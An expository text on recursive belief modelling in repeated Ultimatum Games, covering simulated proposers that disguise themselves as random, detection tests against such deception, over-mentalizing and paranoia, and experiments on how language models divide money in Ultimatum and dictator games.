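### A partner who also has beliefs

To predict the trustee's reply, the investor has to consider what the trustee thinks of him, which depends on what she thinks he thinks of her, and so on without end. Ray and colleagues limit this reasoning by giving each player a fixed level of strategic thinking and assuming that each treats the partner as one level lower. They cite an estimate that people take only about 1.5 steps of this reasoning on average.

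Their program is closely related to a more general framework, the interactive partially observable Markov decision process, which Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi set out in *A Framework for Sequential Planning in Multi-Agent Settings* (2005). The non-interactive version describes an agent that can't observe everything it needs to know, such as a robot unsure of its position in a building. The agent assigns a probability to each possible situation, revises these probabilities after every observation, and chooses actions for their long-run value. The interactive version adds other agents' preferences, beliefs and intended actions to the unknowns. If there are no other agents, it reduces to the non-interactive version.

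Exact solutions are usually impractical to compute, and *Interactive POMDP Lite* (2013) gives three reasons. The range of possible beliefs about another agent's beliefs is enormous and may be infinite, the number of possible plans grows exponentially with the length of the game, and each further layer of beliefs makes both problems worse. Even without nested beliefs, a 12-round Ultimatum Game with 11 possible offers and two possible replies can unfold in 22¹² ways, or about 13 quadrillion. Ray's program checks every possibility for the next three stages and samples randomly after that.

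### The repeated Ultimatum Game

*ℵ-IPOMDP* (Alon, Barnby and colleagues, 2026) applies this framework to an Ultimatum Game in which the same two simulated players divide a pie of 1 unit in each of 12 rounds. Offers run from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1. The players differ in their depth of mentalizing, the number of layers of "I think that you think" they can represent. Depths are numbered from −1.

| Depth | How the player treats its partner | Example in this game |
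|---|---|---|
| −1 | Has no model of the partner | A proposer that makes random offers or follows a simple rule |
| 0 | As a player of depth −1 | A responder that infers which kind of proposer it faces |
| 1 | As a player of depth 0 | A proposer that predicts what the responder will infer from an offer |
| 2 | As a player of depth 1 | A responder that expects the proposer to manipulate its inferences |

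A player of depth 0 has first-order beliefs, and a player of depth 1 also has second-order beliefs. The main example pairs a proposer of depth −1 with a responder of depth 0.

The proposer is one of three types. A random proposer is equally likely to make any of the 11 offers, whatever the responder did before. The other two types are threshold proposers, one requiring a minimum share of 0.1 and the other 0.5. If m is the minimum share, an accepted offer of x is worth 1 − x − m to the proposer.

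A threshold proposer keeps a range of offers it will consider and has no beliefs about the responder. After a rejection it considers only higher offers, and after an acceptance it considers nothing above the accepted offer. It chooses from this range by softmax, valuing each offer for the current round only, as though the responder would accept it. It stops raising its offers when a higher one would leave it with less than its minimum share, so one type offers at most 0.5 and the other at most 0.9.

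### Updating after the first offer

Suppose that the responder considers the three types equally likely and the first offer is 0.1. A threshold proposer's first offer can be anything from 0.1 to 1. At a temperature of 0.1, each step up the scale lowers the value of the offer by exactly T, so each offer is about 37% as likely as the one below it. The probability of opening at 0.1 is therefore

1 / (1 + e⁻¹ + e⁻² + … + e⁻⁹) ≈ 0.63.

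Alon and colleagues give this temperature for the responder and describe it as common knowledge. The calculation assumes that threshold proposers have the same temperature. A random proposer opens at 0.1 with probability 1/11, or about 0.09.

| Type of proposer | Probability before the offer | Chance of opening at 0.1 | The two multiplied | Probability after the offer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.333 | 0.091 | 0.030 | 0.067 |
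| Minimum share of 0.1 | 0.333 | 0.632 | 0.211 | 0.466 |
| Minimum share of 0.5 | 0.333 | 0.632 | 0.211 | 0.466 |

The last column shows each product divided by 0.452, the sum of all three. A single low offer has reduced the probability that the proposer is random from one-third to about 0.07.

The minimum share lowers the value of every offer by the same amount, so it cancels out of the softmax formula. The two threshold types therefore behave alike until one of them reaches its limit, and behavior before that point gives no evidence about which threshold the proposer has.

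The proposer's reaction to a rejection provides more evidence. If the responder rejects 0.1 and the next offer is 0.2, the probability that the proposer is random falls to about 0.01. If the next offer is 0.1 again or 0, the proposer must be random, because a threshold proposer that hasn't reached its limit always raises its offer after a rejection.

### Strategic rejection

A responder that accepts 0.1 from a threshold proposer in the first round will receive 0.1 in every later round, because the proposer has ruled out any higher threshold. Rejecting the offer forfeits 0.1 now but raises later offers. In the simplest case, each rejection raises the next offer by one step and the proposer repeats the first offer that the responder accepts, so the responder's total depends on how many offers it rejects first.

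| First offer accepted | Rounds rejected | Total over 12 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0 | 1.2 |
| 0.3 | 2 | 3.0 |
| 0.5 | 4 | 4.0 |
| 0.6 | 5 | 4.2 |
| 0.7 | 6 | 4.2 |
| 0.9 | 8 | 3.6 |

The responder can start rejecting offers without knowing the proposer's minimum share, because holding out for 0.5 is worthwhile against either type. Rejecting an offer of 0.5 is riskier. If the proposer's minimum share is 0.1, the rejection leads to a better offer and adds 0.2 to the responder's total, but if it is 0.5, the offer stays the same and the responder loses 0.5. When the two types are equally likely, the responder should accept 0.5.

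Alon, Schulz and colleagues simulated a very similar game in *(Mal)adaptive Mentalizing in the Cognitive Hierarchy, and Its Link to Paranoia* (2024). Their responder also settled for 0.5 if it had no minimum of its own.

None of this works against a random proposer. Its offers average 0.5 whatever the responder does, so rejecting 0.1 loses 0.1. The responder does best by accepting everything, which earns 6 on average over the 12 rounds. After an opening offer of 0.1, the responder rejects because doing so has about a 93% chance of gaining around 2.8 over the game and a 7% chance of losing 0.1.

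In a single game, refusing 1 coin out of 10 suggests that a responder dislikes being behind. Under the inequity-aversion formula, her α must be above one-eighth. The simulated responder wants only to maximize its own total, but it rejects the same share because it expects a better offer next time. An observer who applied the single-game formula to this rejection would mistake a belief about the proposer for a dislike of inequality. The observer would also overestimate the responder's minimum acceptable offer in a single game, which could be as low as 0.1.

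The onlooker can learn more from when a rejection occurs. No offers follow the twelfth round, so a responder that wants only money has no reason to refuse one then. However, the responder's choices are noisy too. At a temperature of 0.1, it would still reject a final offer of 0.1 about 27% of the time, so one late refusal is weak evidence of anything but noise. Several late refusals, or refusals of offers that the responder knows to be random, would be better evidence that it has a minimum acceptable offer. Alon, Schulz and colleagues included responders with a minimum of 0.35, which refuse anything lower even from a random proposer.

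Alon and colleagues classify strategic rejection as a form of deception, because the proposer starts to act as though the responder wouldn't accept a low offer. This stretches the usual meaning of a false belief, because a proposer of depth −1 has no beliefs about the responder, only a range of offers that narrows after each reply.

### Do people reject strategically?

*Humans use forward thinking to exploit social controllability* (Na, Chung and colleagues, 2021) tested whether people refuse offers in order to improve later ones. Forty-eight people in a brain scanner played as responders, with $20 to be split in each round. They thought they were playing against two teams of proposers, with a new team member making each offer, but a computer made all the offers. For one team, refusing an offer raised the next one by $0, $1 or $2 with equal chance, and accepting it lowered the next one by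 an amount chosen the same way. For the other team, offers varied randomly around $5. Nobody told the participants about this difference.

| Offer | Refused when refusals raised later offers | Refused when offers were random |
|---|---|---|
| $1–3 | 77% | 87% |
| $4–6 | 66% | 45% |
| $7–9 | 28% | 8% |

Participants refused middling and high offers significantly more often from the team whose later offers rose after a refusal. These refusals raised that team's average offer to $5.90, compared with $4.80 from the other team. The difference in refusals of low offers was not significant. A dislike of small shares can't explain why the same people treated the same sums differently. Na and colleagues found that these decisions were best described by a model in which people plan two rounds ahead, and an online experiment with 1,342 people also supported the idea that people plan ahead.

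Unlike the simulated responder, which accepts everything from a random proposer, these people refused most of the lowest random offers, so many probably disliked small shares as well. On a scale from 0 to 100, they rated their control over the random team's offers at 44 on average, although they had none. According to the fitted model, they expected a refusal to raise that team's next offer by about $1. Some of their refusals may therefore also have been strategic, but based on a false belief.

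Azar, Lahav and Voslinsky (2015), in *Beliefs and social behavior in a multi-period ultimatum game*, asked human players about their beliefs as they played. After a rejection, proposers raised their next offer, as threshold proposers do, but did not change their stated belief about the smallest amount that responders would accept. They may have been following a simple rule like the threshold proposer's, or their answers may not have captured the beliefs they acted on. Responders predicted offers inaccurately and did not improve over time, whereas the simulated responder identifies its partner's type within a round or two.

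### Proposers with beliefs of their own

The threshold proposer is also a poor model of people because human proposers usually consider what the responder will accept. *Simultaneously Modeling Humans' Preferences and their Beliefs about Others' Preferences* (Ficici and Pfeffer, 2008) used softmax to estimate proposers' preferences together with their beliefs about others' preferences. Earlier negotiation experiments had found that people often offer more than they need to, which could result from either their preferences or their beliefs.

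In the experiment, 69 people traded coloured chips, which they needed to cross a board and score points. A proposer suggested an exchange, and the responder could accept it, take another player's offer or decline both. Unlike the division of a pie, a trade could benefit both players. In the model, a proposer puts some weight on his own gain and some on the responder's, and he assumes that she uses similar weights. The model multiplies each offer's value to him by the probability he assigns to her accepting it, then converts the results into choice probabilities with softmax.

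Manski's six proposers showed that different wants and beliefs can produce the same offer. Ficici and Pfeffer proved that, within their model, no two combinations of wants and beliefs produce the same behaviour across all possible offers. When an offer is so good that the responder is sure to accept it, its appeal to the proposer depends only on his wants. How its appeal changes as acceptance becomes less certain reveals his beliefs. The proof applies to each kind of proposer separately and depends on the formula being right. Ficici and Pfeffer point out that a dislike of risk, which they left out, could also make people generous.

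They fitted several versions of the model to 536 offers and tested each on offers left out of its fitting. Proposers had dozens or hundreds of possible trades to choose from, so even the best version gave the trade they chose a typical probability of only 1.7%, compared with 0.7% for random guessing. That version allowed proposers' beliefs to be wrong. A version in which all proposers had correct beliefs did almost as well, and the difference was not quite significant (p = 0.07), so any errors in belief were probably small on average.

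The version that did clearly worse assumed that proposers expect responders to want exactly what they want themselves. It predicted offers less accurately (1.1%) than a version with no beliefs about the responder (1.2%). Other experiments have found that selfish people tend to expect more selfishness from others, but a model that treats this tendency as a strict rule can predict worse than one that leaves it out.

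### What the responder has to know in advance

The simulated responder in the repeated Ultimatum Game is given a list of every type of proposer it could meet and how each one behaves. It also assumes that the proposer's type stays fixed throughout the game. It uses Bayes' rule to divide probability among the listed types, so it cannot infer a type that is missing from the list. If the proposer were a generous person who always offered 0.4, the responder would soon assign most of the probability to the random type, because no other type on the list could plausibly keep making that offer.

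Small differences in the assumed types can also reverse an inference. In the 2024 version, threshold proposers can offer nothing, and they almost always do so in the first round because the temperature is only 0.01. An opening offer of 0.1 would therefore imply a probability of about 99.9% that the proposer is random, compared with 7% in the 2026 version.

The responder also has to know the amount of noise. If threshold proposers open at 0.1 or more, as in the 2026 version, the temperature affects the first update as follows.

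| Temperature | Chance that a threshold proposer opens at 0.1 | Probability of "random" after an offer of 0.1 | Probability of "random" after an offer of 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | Almost 100% | 4% | Almost 100% |
| 0.1 | 63% | 7% | 59% |
| 1 | 15% | 23% | 29% |

At a temperature of 1, neither offer moves the responder's probability far from its starting value of 33%. In simulations by Alon, Schulz and colleagues at this temperature, the responder could barely identify the proposer's type even after many rounds. A responder that assumed a temperature of 0.01 when the true temperature was 1 would do worse, because it would be almost certain that any threshold proposer who happened to open at 0.4 was random.

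The last assumption is how deeply a player reasons about its partner. A responder of depth 0 can't represent a proposer that anticipates its inferences, so a proposer of depth 1 can pass for a random one and get low offers accepted. More depth protects against this, but a responder of depth 2 treats every proposer as either random or of depth 1, which makes it slower to recognise one that is actually random. Alon, Schulz and colleagues found that this took a responder of depth 2 five rounds on average, compared with two for a responder of depth 0, because it had to rule out a proposer that was only pretending to be random.

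The responder did even worse against the simple threshold proposers. Their very low opening offers didn't match its model of a cunning proposer, so it classified these proposers as random and accepted most of their offers. They therefore had no reason to offer more, and the responder never received the rising offers that would have corrected its mistake.

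## Deceiving a partner who learns from offers, and detecting it

The simulated responder in the repeated Ultimatum Game infers what type of proposer it faces from the offers it receives. A proposer with a depth of mentalizing of 1 can predict this inference because it knows which types the responder considers and how each offer will change the probabilities the responder assigns to them. It can therefore choose offers based on the beliefs they will produce.

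The proposer does best if the responder thinks its offers are random, because the responder accepts any offer from a random proposer but holds out for more from a threshold proposer.

### Passing for a random proposer

In the earlier example, the responder considered a random proposer and two threshold proposers equally likely, and an opening offer of 0.1 cut the probability of "random" from one-third to 0.07. Suppose the proposer opens with 0.5 instead. A random proposer makes this offer with probability 1/11, or 0.0909. At a temperature of 0.1, each threshold proposer makes it with a probability of only 0.0116, because it prefers to offer less. The probability of "random" rises to

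0.0909 / (0.0909 + 0.0116 + 0.0116) ≈ 0.80.

The responder accepts the 0.5. What it believes next depends on how sharply the proposer cuts its offer.

| Second offer | Chance that a threshold proposer makes it | Probability of "random" afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 64% | 36% |
| 0.2 | 23% | 60% |
| 0.3 | 9% | 81% |
| 0.4 | 3% | 92% |
| 0.6 or more | 0% | 100% |

An immediate cut to 0.1 would undo most of the disguise. The responder would think a threshold proposer more likely and reject the offer. But if the proposer offered 0.1 again, the responder would become certain that the proposer was random. Bayes' rule can't raise a type's probability from zero, so the responder would then accept 0.1 in each of the ten remaining rounds. Without noise in its choices, the responder would finish the game with 1.5 and the proposer with 9.5.

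Alon and colleagues found much the same pattern in their 2026 simulations. The proposer opened with a fairly high offer, then cut its offers sharply, and the responder considered "random" the most likely proposer type throughout the game. On average, a proposer with a minimum share of 0.1 kept 40% more than the responder expected, and one with a minimum share of 0.5 kept 70% more. If the responder expected a random proposer to keep half the pie, these proposers kept about 0.7 and 0.85 of it, respectively.

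The trick works because a random proposer is as likely to make twelve offers of 0.1 as any other particular sequence of twelve, so a run of low offers counts against "random" only if another type on the responder's list predicts it better. Removing the random type from the list wouldn't necessarily help, because a deceiver can imitate any type that the responder treats better than the deceiver's own.

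Deceivers can also open with a lower offer. In the 2024 version of the game, threshold proposers almost always open by offering nothing, and Alon and colleagues found that deceivers opened with only 0.1 to 0.4.

### Four conditions for deception

Alon and colleagues count a plan as deceptive if it meets four conditions:

- The deceiver expects to earn at least as much from it as from any other plan.
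- For part of the game, the victim thinks a false type is at least as likely as the true one.
- The false belief leads the victim to do something that benefits the deceiver and is worse for the victim than what it would have done if it had seen through the trick.
- The deceiver reasons more deeply than the victim, so the victim can't represent what the deceiver is doing.

The disguised proposer meets all four. It gives up some money in the first round to earn more later. The responder mistakes it for a random proposer and accepts offers it would otherwise reject. A depth-0 responder also can't consider that a proposer might be choosing offers to mislead it.

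The third condition is hard to measure during a game because the victim can't calculate what it would have earned if it had understood the trick. Alon and colleagues therefore compare what it earned with what it expected to earn. But a responder also earns less than it expected if a truly random proposer happens to make low offers, so a shortfall doesn't prove deception.

The fourth condition makes this definition narrower than the everyday one, because it excludes lies that the victim could have understood but didn't suspect. The business students who lied about the size of the pie deceived their partners in the everyday sense but not in this one, because their partners knew that people lie.

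### Noticing that no known type fits

A responder that can't understand the trick may still notice that something is wrong. Alon and colleagues compare it to an ant colony whose guards may not recognize a parasite that looks like an ant, but can notice that it eats without working. Their responder applies two tests to every type on its list after each round.

The first test checks whether the offers look typical of that type. The responder simulates 200 sequences of offers and compresses each one with gzip, a file-compression program. Repetitive sequences shrink more than varied ones. The responder then compresses the sequence it received and checks whether it shrank by a typical amount. A setting called δ determines how strict the test is. At a δ of 0.1, the result must fall between the 10th and 90th percentiles of the simulated results, and at 0.3, between the 30th and 70th. The measure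 is rough because there are at most 12 offers to compress.

The second test uses a similar setting, ω, to check whether the responder's total earnings are typical. Suppose the responder has accepted offers of 0.5, 0.1 and 0.1, for a total of 0.7. Three random offers would add up to 0.7 or less only about 9% of the time. At an ω of 0.1, this total is just low enough for the responder to rule out "random" after the third round. An unusually high total also fails the test, even though the responder benefits from it.

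The responder assumes that proposers can't change type, so if a type fails either test, the responder rules it out for the rest of the game. When no types are left, the responder stops relying on its beliefs about the proposer.

The tests show only that no proposer type the responder knows was likely to produce these offers and earnings. Alon and colleagues infer deception from this by assuming that the responder's model is correct in every respect except the proposer's depth. The responder can then conclude that it is being deceived, but it can't tell how, what the deceiver wants, or what the deceiver will do next.

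In real bargaining, an unfamiliar partner may be honest. The responder's list does not include a generous proposer who always offers 0.4, and such repetitive offers would probably fail the first test. The responder might then treat a generous person as a deceiver.

### A threat that the deceiver can foresee

After the alarm, the responder rejects every remaining offer, a policy known as a grim trigger. This costs both players money, and it would be a poor response to a proposer that couldn't anticipate it. A proposer of depth 1 can anticipate it, because the simulation it uses to deceive the responder includes the responder's tests. The proposer can therefore predict which offers would set off the alarm, which makes the threat effective.

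In the simulations, deceivers still pretended to be random, but they had to vary their offers to pass the first test and make some higher offers to pass the second. With a δ of 0.1 and an ω of 0.3, the ratio of the proposer's total earnings to the responder's fell by more than 40%.

The gap can shrink without the responder earning more. Without the tests, the responder could expect to earn about 0.1 per round against a deceiver. When the deceiver's minimum share was 0.1, most test settings raised this and the best doubled it, but some cut it by more than half. When the deceiver's minimum share was 0.5, the responder earned more than 0.1 only with both tests at their most lenient. At other settings, the deceiver soon set off the alarm, and both players lost most of what they could have earned.

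The deceivers' different minimum shares can explain the difference between them. A proposer that imitates random offers perfectly keeps half the pie on average. This is worth 0.4 per round to a proposer whose minimum share is 0.1, but nothing to one whose minimum share is 0.5. The second deceiver therefore has little reason to keep imitating random offers convincingly.

### False alarms

The tests also flag proposers that really are random. At a δ of 0.1, about 10% of random sequences should fall below the accepted range and 10% above it, so roughly one in five would fail the first test at any given point. The responder repeats both tests every round and never reinstates a type, so the risk of a false alarm grows as the game goes on. In the simulations, that probability stayed below one-half at the most lenient settings but rose to almost 1 at the strictest. Alon and colleagues call the mechanism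 "overly aggressive".

Even at lenient settings, false alarms reduced the responder's earnings against a random proposer from 0.5 per round to about 0.4. At face value, these figures mean that the defence earns the responder at most 0.1 more per round against a deceiver with a minimum share of 0.1, and at least 0.1 less against a random proposer. It would therefore raise average earnings only if these deceivers were at least as common as the random proposers they imitate.

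Alon and colleagues suggest replacing the pass-or-fail result with a measure of how well each type fits, so that the responder could react more mildly to weak evidence. They also note that if players could communicate, a warning might be enough to stop a deceiver. The model they tested includes neither change.

They did test the mechanism in a second game, in which one player's gain is the other's loss. The row player picks the top or bottom row of a payoff table while the column player picks a column. There are two possible tables, and only the row player may know which one is in use. Each number in the tables is the amount the row player wins.

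| | Left | Middle | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Table 1, top row | 4 | 0 | 2 |
| Table 1, bottom row | 4 | 0 | −2 |
| Table 2, top row | 0 | 4 | −2 |
| Table 2, bottom row | 0 | 4 | 2 |

A simple row player who knows that Table 1 is in use picks the top row, which wins 2 on average if the column is random. The column player infers from this choice that Table 1 is in use and picks the middle column, so neither player wins anything. A row player who reasons more deeply can pick the bottom row first, as though Table 2 were in use. The column player then picks the left column and loses 4.

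A column player who reasons more deeply still will see through this and pick the right column, so the row player loses 2. A row player without the alarm attributes this choice to noise, but one with the alarm recognises it as untypical and switches to the top row, which has the better worst case. The column player then does best with the middle column, and both players get nothing. Here the cautious policy leads to a fair result without destroying any money, whereas in the Ultimatum Game the grim trigger punishes both players.

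### Sellers who discount what they see

A player can also resist deception by reasoning one level deeper than the deceiver. *A (Dis-)information Theory of Revealed and Unrevealed Preferences* (Alon, Schulz and colleagues, 2023) simulates this with a buyer and a seller. The buyer walks to either an apple or an orange and eats it. The seller sees the choice and the distance to each fruit, then sets a price for each, and the buyer buys one. The buyer's values for the two fruits add up to 10, as do the two distances and the two prices.

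Suppose the buyer values the orange at 10 and the apple at 0. The apple is 1 step away and the orange is 9 steps away, and each step costs 1. A buyer who doesn't think about the seller walks to the orange and gains 10 − 9 = 1. The seller infers that the orange is worth at least 9 to this buyer and charges 9 for it, so the buyer gains only 1 more.

A buyer of depth 1 walks to the apple instead and loses 1. Almost any buyer might have picked a fruit that close, so the seller learns little and, ignoring noise, charges about 5 for each fruit. The buyer then buys the orange and gains 10 − 5 = 5. The buyer's total is 4 rather than 2, and the seller receives about 5 instead of 9.

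A seller of depth 2 expects the buyer to bluff. When the apple is very close, the seller knows that buyers will pick it whatever they prefer, so the choice doesn't change the seller's beliefs. If the buyer walks to the more distant fruit, the seller treats this as especially strong evidence, because a bluffing buyer would have chosen the near one. The game is played only once, so the seller's scepticism comes from its model of the buyer rather than from experience. This scepticism keeps the seller from forming a false belief, but it can't reveal which fruit the buyer prefers.

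Alon and colleagues found that a depth-3 buyer could do little more against this seller, mainly when the two fruits were about equally far away. In this game, the benefits of extra depth seem to level off quickly.

The same problem affects any attempt to infer a player's preferences from a choice. Someone who walks 9 steps for an orange probably likes oranges, but someone who walks 1 step for an apple may be trying to influence an observer. To interpret either choice, the observer needs to know whether the person expected it to affect what happens next.

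### Too much depth

Greater depth also helps a responder in the repeated Ultimatum Game. In the 2024 simulations, a responder of depth 2 recognised the disguised proposer and deceived it in return. A responder with no minimum acceptable offer rejected low offers as though its minimum were 0.35. The proposer believed the responder had this minimum and, if its own minimum share was high, raised its offers. The proposer still kept the larger share, since it never had to offer more than 0.4.

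The same depth of reasoning can be harmful when the partner is simple. *Between prudence and paranoia* (Alon, Schulz and colleagues, 2023) first reported this problem, and the 2024 paper developed it. It is called over-mentalizing: reading more strategy into someone's behaviour than it contains. Alon and colleagues give the example of a friend who doesn't wave back at you in the street. She may not have seen you. With more layers of reasoning, you might think that she saw you and ignored you, or even that she followed you there to upset you.

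A responder of depth 2 makes a similar mistake when it suspects a truly random proposer of pretending, but this had only a limited effect on its earnings. Most of its losses came from mistaking threshold proposers for random ones and so wrongly thinking that it couldn't influence them. That mistake is closer to helplessness than to distrust, and the word "paranoia" better fits its suspicion of random proposers.

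Noise alone didn't make the responder suspicious. When Alon and colleagues raised the temperature to 1, the responder mistook a random proposer for a fairly generous one that made many mistakes. They conclude that paranoia requires ambiguous behaviour that also looks intentional. They suggest that paranoid people may mentalize too much about simple behaviour, rather than being poor at mentalizing.

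The 2026 paper offers another possible explanation, that an oversensitive alarm makes someone suspicious without any deep reasoning because ordinary behaviour keeps failing the tests. The two explanations predict different choices against a simple threshold proposer. An over-mentalizing responder would keep accepting low offers, while one with an oversensitive alarm would start rejecting every offer, including good ones.

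### Evidence from people

All of these results come from simulations. The 2024 paper proposes an experiment in which people would play at least 12 rounds with computer partners of different depths. The researchers expect people with high levels of paranoia to treat simple partners as more sophisticated than they are. Alon's *Theory of Mind in Partially Observed, Mixed-Motive Games* (2026) summarises all three models and reports no experiments with people.

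People might be harder to deceive in this way than the simulated responder. The disguise works only if the responder accepts low offers that it believes are random. In the experiment by Na and colleagues, people refused most of the lowest offers even when the offers were random. People like these would probably refuse many offers from a proposer that pretended to be random and then cut its offers to 10% of the pie, whatever they believed about the proposer.

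People may also avoid over-mentalizing by changing how deeply they reason, which the simulated players can't do. *A neural signature of adaptive mentalization* describes an experiment in which people played repeated rounds of a game like rock-paper-scissors against human or artificial opponents. According to ZNZ News' *How the brain adapts to other minds*, participants adapted their strategies to their opponents, some more than others. The game has no offers to accept or refuse, so the experiment doesn't show whether people would recognize a disguised proposer. But it suggests that a fixed depth of reasoning describes people's play poorly. Alon now aims to model how agents adjust their depth to their partner and the situation.

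## Language models as players of the Ultimatum Game

Researchers can read a simulated player's beliefs directly, because its program stores them as probabilities. A language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, has no explicit list of these probabilities. It learned to produce text by training on a large amount of human writing, and then on what makes a good assistant. If it offers 4 coins out of 10, researchers have to infer its belief about how likely each offer is to be accepted from its choices and what it writes about them, much as they would with a person.

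Models are convenient subjects in some ways. A researcher can ask a model the same question hundreds of times, without it remembering its earlier answers, and can change a single word between sets. But nobody can pay a model, so its wants must come from its training or from the prompt, the text that describes the game and asks for a move. Describing a model's wants and beliefs summarises its choices, and leaves open whether it has either in the sense that a person does.

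### Generous offers and the risk of refusal

In *How Does AI Distribute the Pie?*, Araujo and Uhlig (2026) asked six models to divide sums of $10, $100, $1,000 and $10,000. The model played for itself in some prompts and advised a human in others, and the responder was either a person or another AI. They repeated each combination 50 times. They also asked each model for the smallest share it would accept as responder. The number in brackets after a model's name is its size in billions of parameters, the values it learns in training.

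| Model | Average share offered | Average minimum acceptable share |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 7.5% | 0.2% |
| Gemma 3 (27B) | 23.2% | 11.8% |
| DeepSeek-R1 Distill (32B) | 33.1% | 16.5% |
| Llama 3.3 (70B) | 44.1% | 10.0% |
| Mistral (7B) | 62.3% | 46.7% |
| Llama 3.2 (3B) | 67.9% | 36.3% |

*Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?* (2026) reports that in earlier experiments models, like people, refused low offers unless a prompt told them to maximise their money. These six models only partly fit that description, since GPT-5 mini would accept almost any offer without that instruction.

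Offers varied widely around the averages. In four of the models, the share offered fell by 5 to 13 percentage points for each tenfold increase in the pie. DeepSeek offered 27 points more to a person than to an AI, while Gemma offered 24 points less. DeepSeek's offers are consistent with a belief that people require a larger share than AIs before accepting, but also with a simple preference for giving money to people.

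Llama 3.3 offered 72 points less when it advised a human than when it played for itself. The responder was the same in both cases, so a belief about the responder can hardly explain such a large difference. The model acted as though only its user's money was worth keeping.

Mistral and Llama 3.2 gave away more than half on average, and so did Llama 3.3 when it played for itself against another AI. Araujo and Uhlig call this the "altruistic mode". The prompt required every reply to contain a short rationale followed by the two amounts. To find out why the models gave so much, the researchers sorted these rationales by type of argument.

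The models justified very generous offers mainly as a way to avoid rejection. Some added that the responder's needs or minimum were unknown, so a large offer was safer. They mentioned fairness mostly as a way to get the offer accepted. Mistral, for instance, advised a human facing an AI to keep $1 and offer $9, arguing that this made a payout more likely.

The arithmetic of acceptance beliefs doesn't support reading the offers as cautious rather than altruistic. A proposer who is sure that the responder will take $9 expects to keep $1 from that offer. An even split would leave him $5 if accepted, so if he wants only money, he should prefer to offer $9 only if he thinks an even split has less than a one in five chance of acceptance and an offer of $8 has less than an even chance. Mistral's own answers as a responder don't suggest such beliefs, since its demands averaged 47%.

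Fear of refusal therefore can't explain the $9 offer unless Mistral had very strange beliefs about the other player. It may have valued reaching a deal more than the money, or it may have written a plausible argument that had little to do with the number. Araujo and Uhlig warn that the rationales show how a model justifies an offer, not necessarily how it calculated it. They don't report how often each argument appeared. They suspect that training models to be helpful and polite has made them too generous, but they didn't test this.

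They estimated how much money the proposers gave up. For AI responders, they assumed the responder had the same minimum as the model making the offer. By this estimate, when the models played for themselves against an AI, Llama 3.3 gave up 96% of what it could have earned and GPT-5 mini gave up about 8%.

The estimates for human responders are less reliable, because Araujo and Uhlig assumed that people accept any offer of at least 25%. Under that assumption, a proposer who offers half keeps 50 when he could have kept 75, so he seems to lose a third of his possible earnings. But most responders in the Dutch experiment would refuse 30% of the pie and accept 45%, so offering them close to half makes financial sense.

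### When the other player can't refuse

A comparison with the dictator game can test for fear of refusal without relying on a model's explanations. Polachek, Romano and Tonguc (2026), in *Strategic Reasoning and Sensitivity to Stakes in the Dictator and Ultimatum Games*, made this comparison with ten models. They adapted their instructions from an experiment that Andersen and colleagues ran in villages in Northeast India. The sums to be divided ranged from 20 to 200,000 rupees, and half the prompts included a statement that the model already had 493 rupees. Each model answered 150 times in every condition.

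The table averages each model's results over the five pie sizes.

| Model | Share given as dictator | Share offered in the Ultimatum Game |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 34% | 45% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 22% | 37% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 15% | 25% |
| Opus 4.1 | 3% | 19% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0% | 4% |
| Sonnet 4.5 | 41% | 37% |
| GPT-4o | 46% | 35% |
| GPT-4 | 49% | 22% |
| Kimi K1.5 | 35% | 5% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 7% | 2% |

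The names of two models are uncertain. The paper calls them GPT-5.1 and Opus 4.1, but its list of software versions gives GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5.

Only the first five models offered more when the responder could refuse, and GPT-3.5 Turbo did so at every pie size except the largest. DeepSeek-R1 gives the clearest evidence that a model acted on a belief. It gave away practically nothing as a dictator, so when it offered more than the minimum in the Ultimatum Game, it was probably trying to avoid a refusal, though its most common offer there was still one rupee.

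Polachek and colleagues conclude that the other five models didn't grasp the strategic difference between the games. Sonnet 4.5 may be an exception, because with a pie of 2,000 rupees it offered 40% in the Ultimatum Game and gave only 20% as a dictator. Kimi's results are much stranger, because it gave 35% as a dictator but offered only 5% in the Ultimatum Game. A proposer willing to give away 35% would offer 5% to someone who can refuse only if he thought smaller offers were safer. No ordinary belief about acceptance produces this pattern, so Kimi's wants, or whatever takes their place, must have differed between the two prompts.

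The wording of the prompts may be responsible. The ultimatum prompt contained a long argument that a responder who wants money should accept any positive offer, so the lowest offer would earn the proposer the most. The dictator prompt included a much shorter statement that giving the minimum was most profitable. A model that accepted the longer argument would offer very little, whatever it had learned about real responders, and its offer would reflect a belief that the experimenters had suggested to it.

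The prompt also began with an instruction to respond as if human, so an offer could be the model's prediction of what a person would do rather than its own best move. When the researchers repeated the instruction near the end of the prompt, without changing anything about the responder, Kimi's offers rose by about 30 percentage points and Opus's by about 21, while Sonnet's fell by 7.

If the models were predicting human behaviour, most predicted it badly. The villagers had offered 19% on average, and their offers fell from 24% of the smallest pie to 12% of the largest. Opus and GPT-4 came close to that average, but their offers did not fall in the same way as the pie grew. Only Gemini 1.5 Pro's offers fell steadily, and they were far lower than the villagers'.

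### Assigned personalities

Another approach is to assign a model preferences and then test whether reasoning about the other player changes its behaviour. Yadav, Lan and colleagues (2025) did this in *Effects of Theory of Mind and Prosocial Beliefs on Steering Human-Aligned Behaviors*, simulating 2,700 games between two copies of the same model. They used GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, o3-mini, Llama 3.3 (70B), Llama 3.1 (8B) and the distilled version of DeepSeek-R1 that Araujo and Uhlig tested.

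Each player received what the title calls a "prosocial belief", which was really an assigned personality. The prompt defined greedy, fair and selfless people and specified which one the model was. A fair person, for example, was "willing to share equally". In the terms used so far, the prompt assigned a want and gave no information about the player's partner.

The players also received one of five reasoning instructions: think step by step; describe their own beliefs, desires and intentions; describe the other player's; describe both; or simply answer. Nine pairs of personalities, five instructions, six models and ten repetitions make 2,700 games.

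Unlike in the standard game, the players had up to five rounds to agree on how to divide $10. A refusal led to a new offer, except in the last round, when it cost them the money. A player could therefore refuse an early offer in the hope of a better one, as in the repeated games described earlier, and not because they objected to the split.

Yadav and colleagues measured how far each player strayed from a "human norm". Under this norm, a greedy proposer should open by asking for at least 70% of the pie, a fair one for 50% and a selfless one for at most 30%. A greedy responder should accept at least 60%, a fair one exactly 50% and a selfless one at most 40%. The researchers set these figures by rule of thumb after reading earlier experiments, and didn't measure how people play when told to be greedy or selfless.

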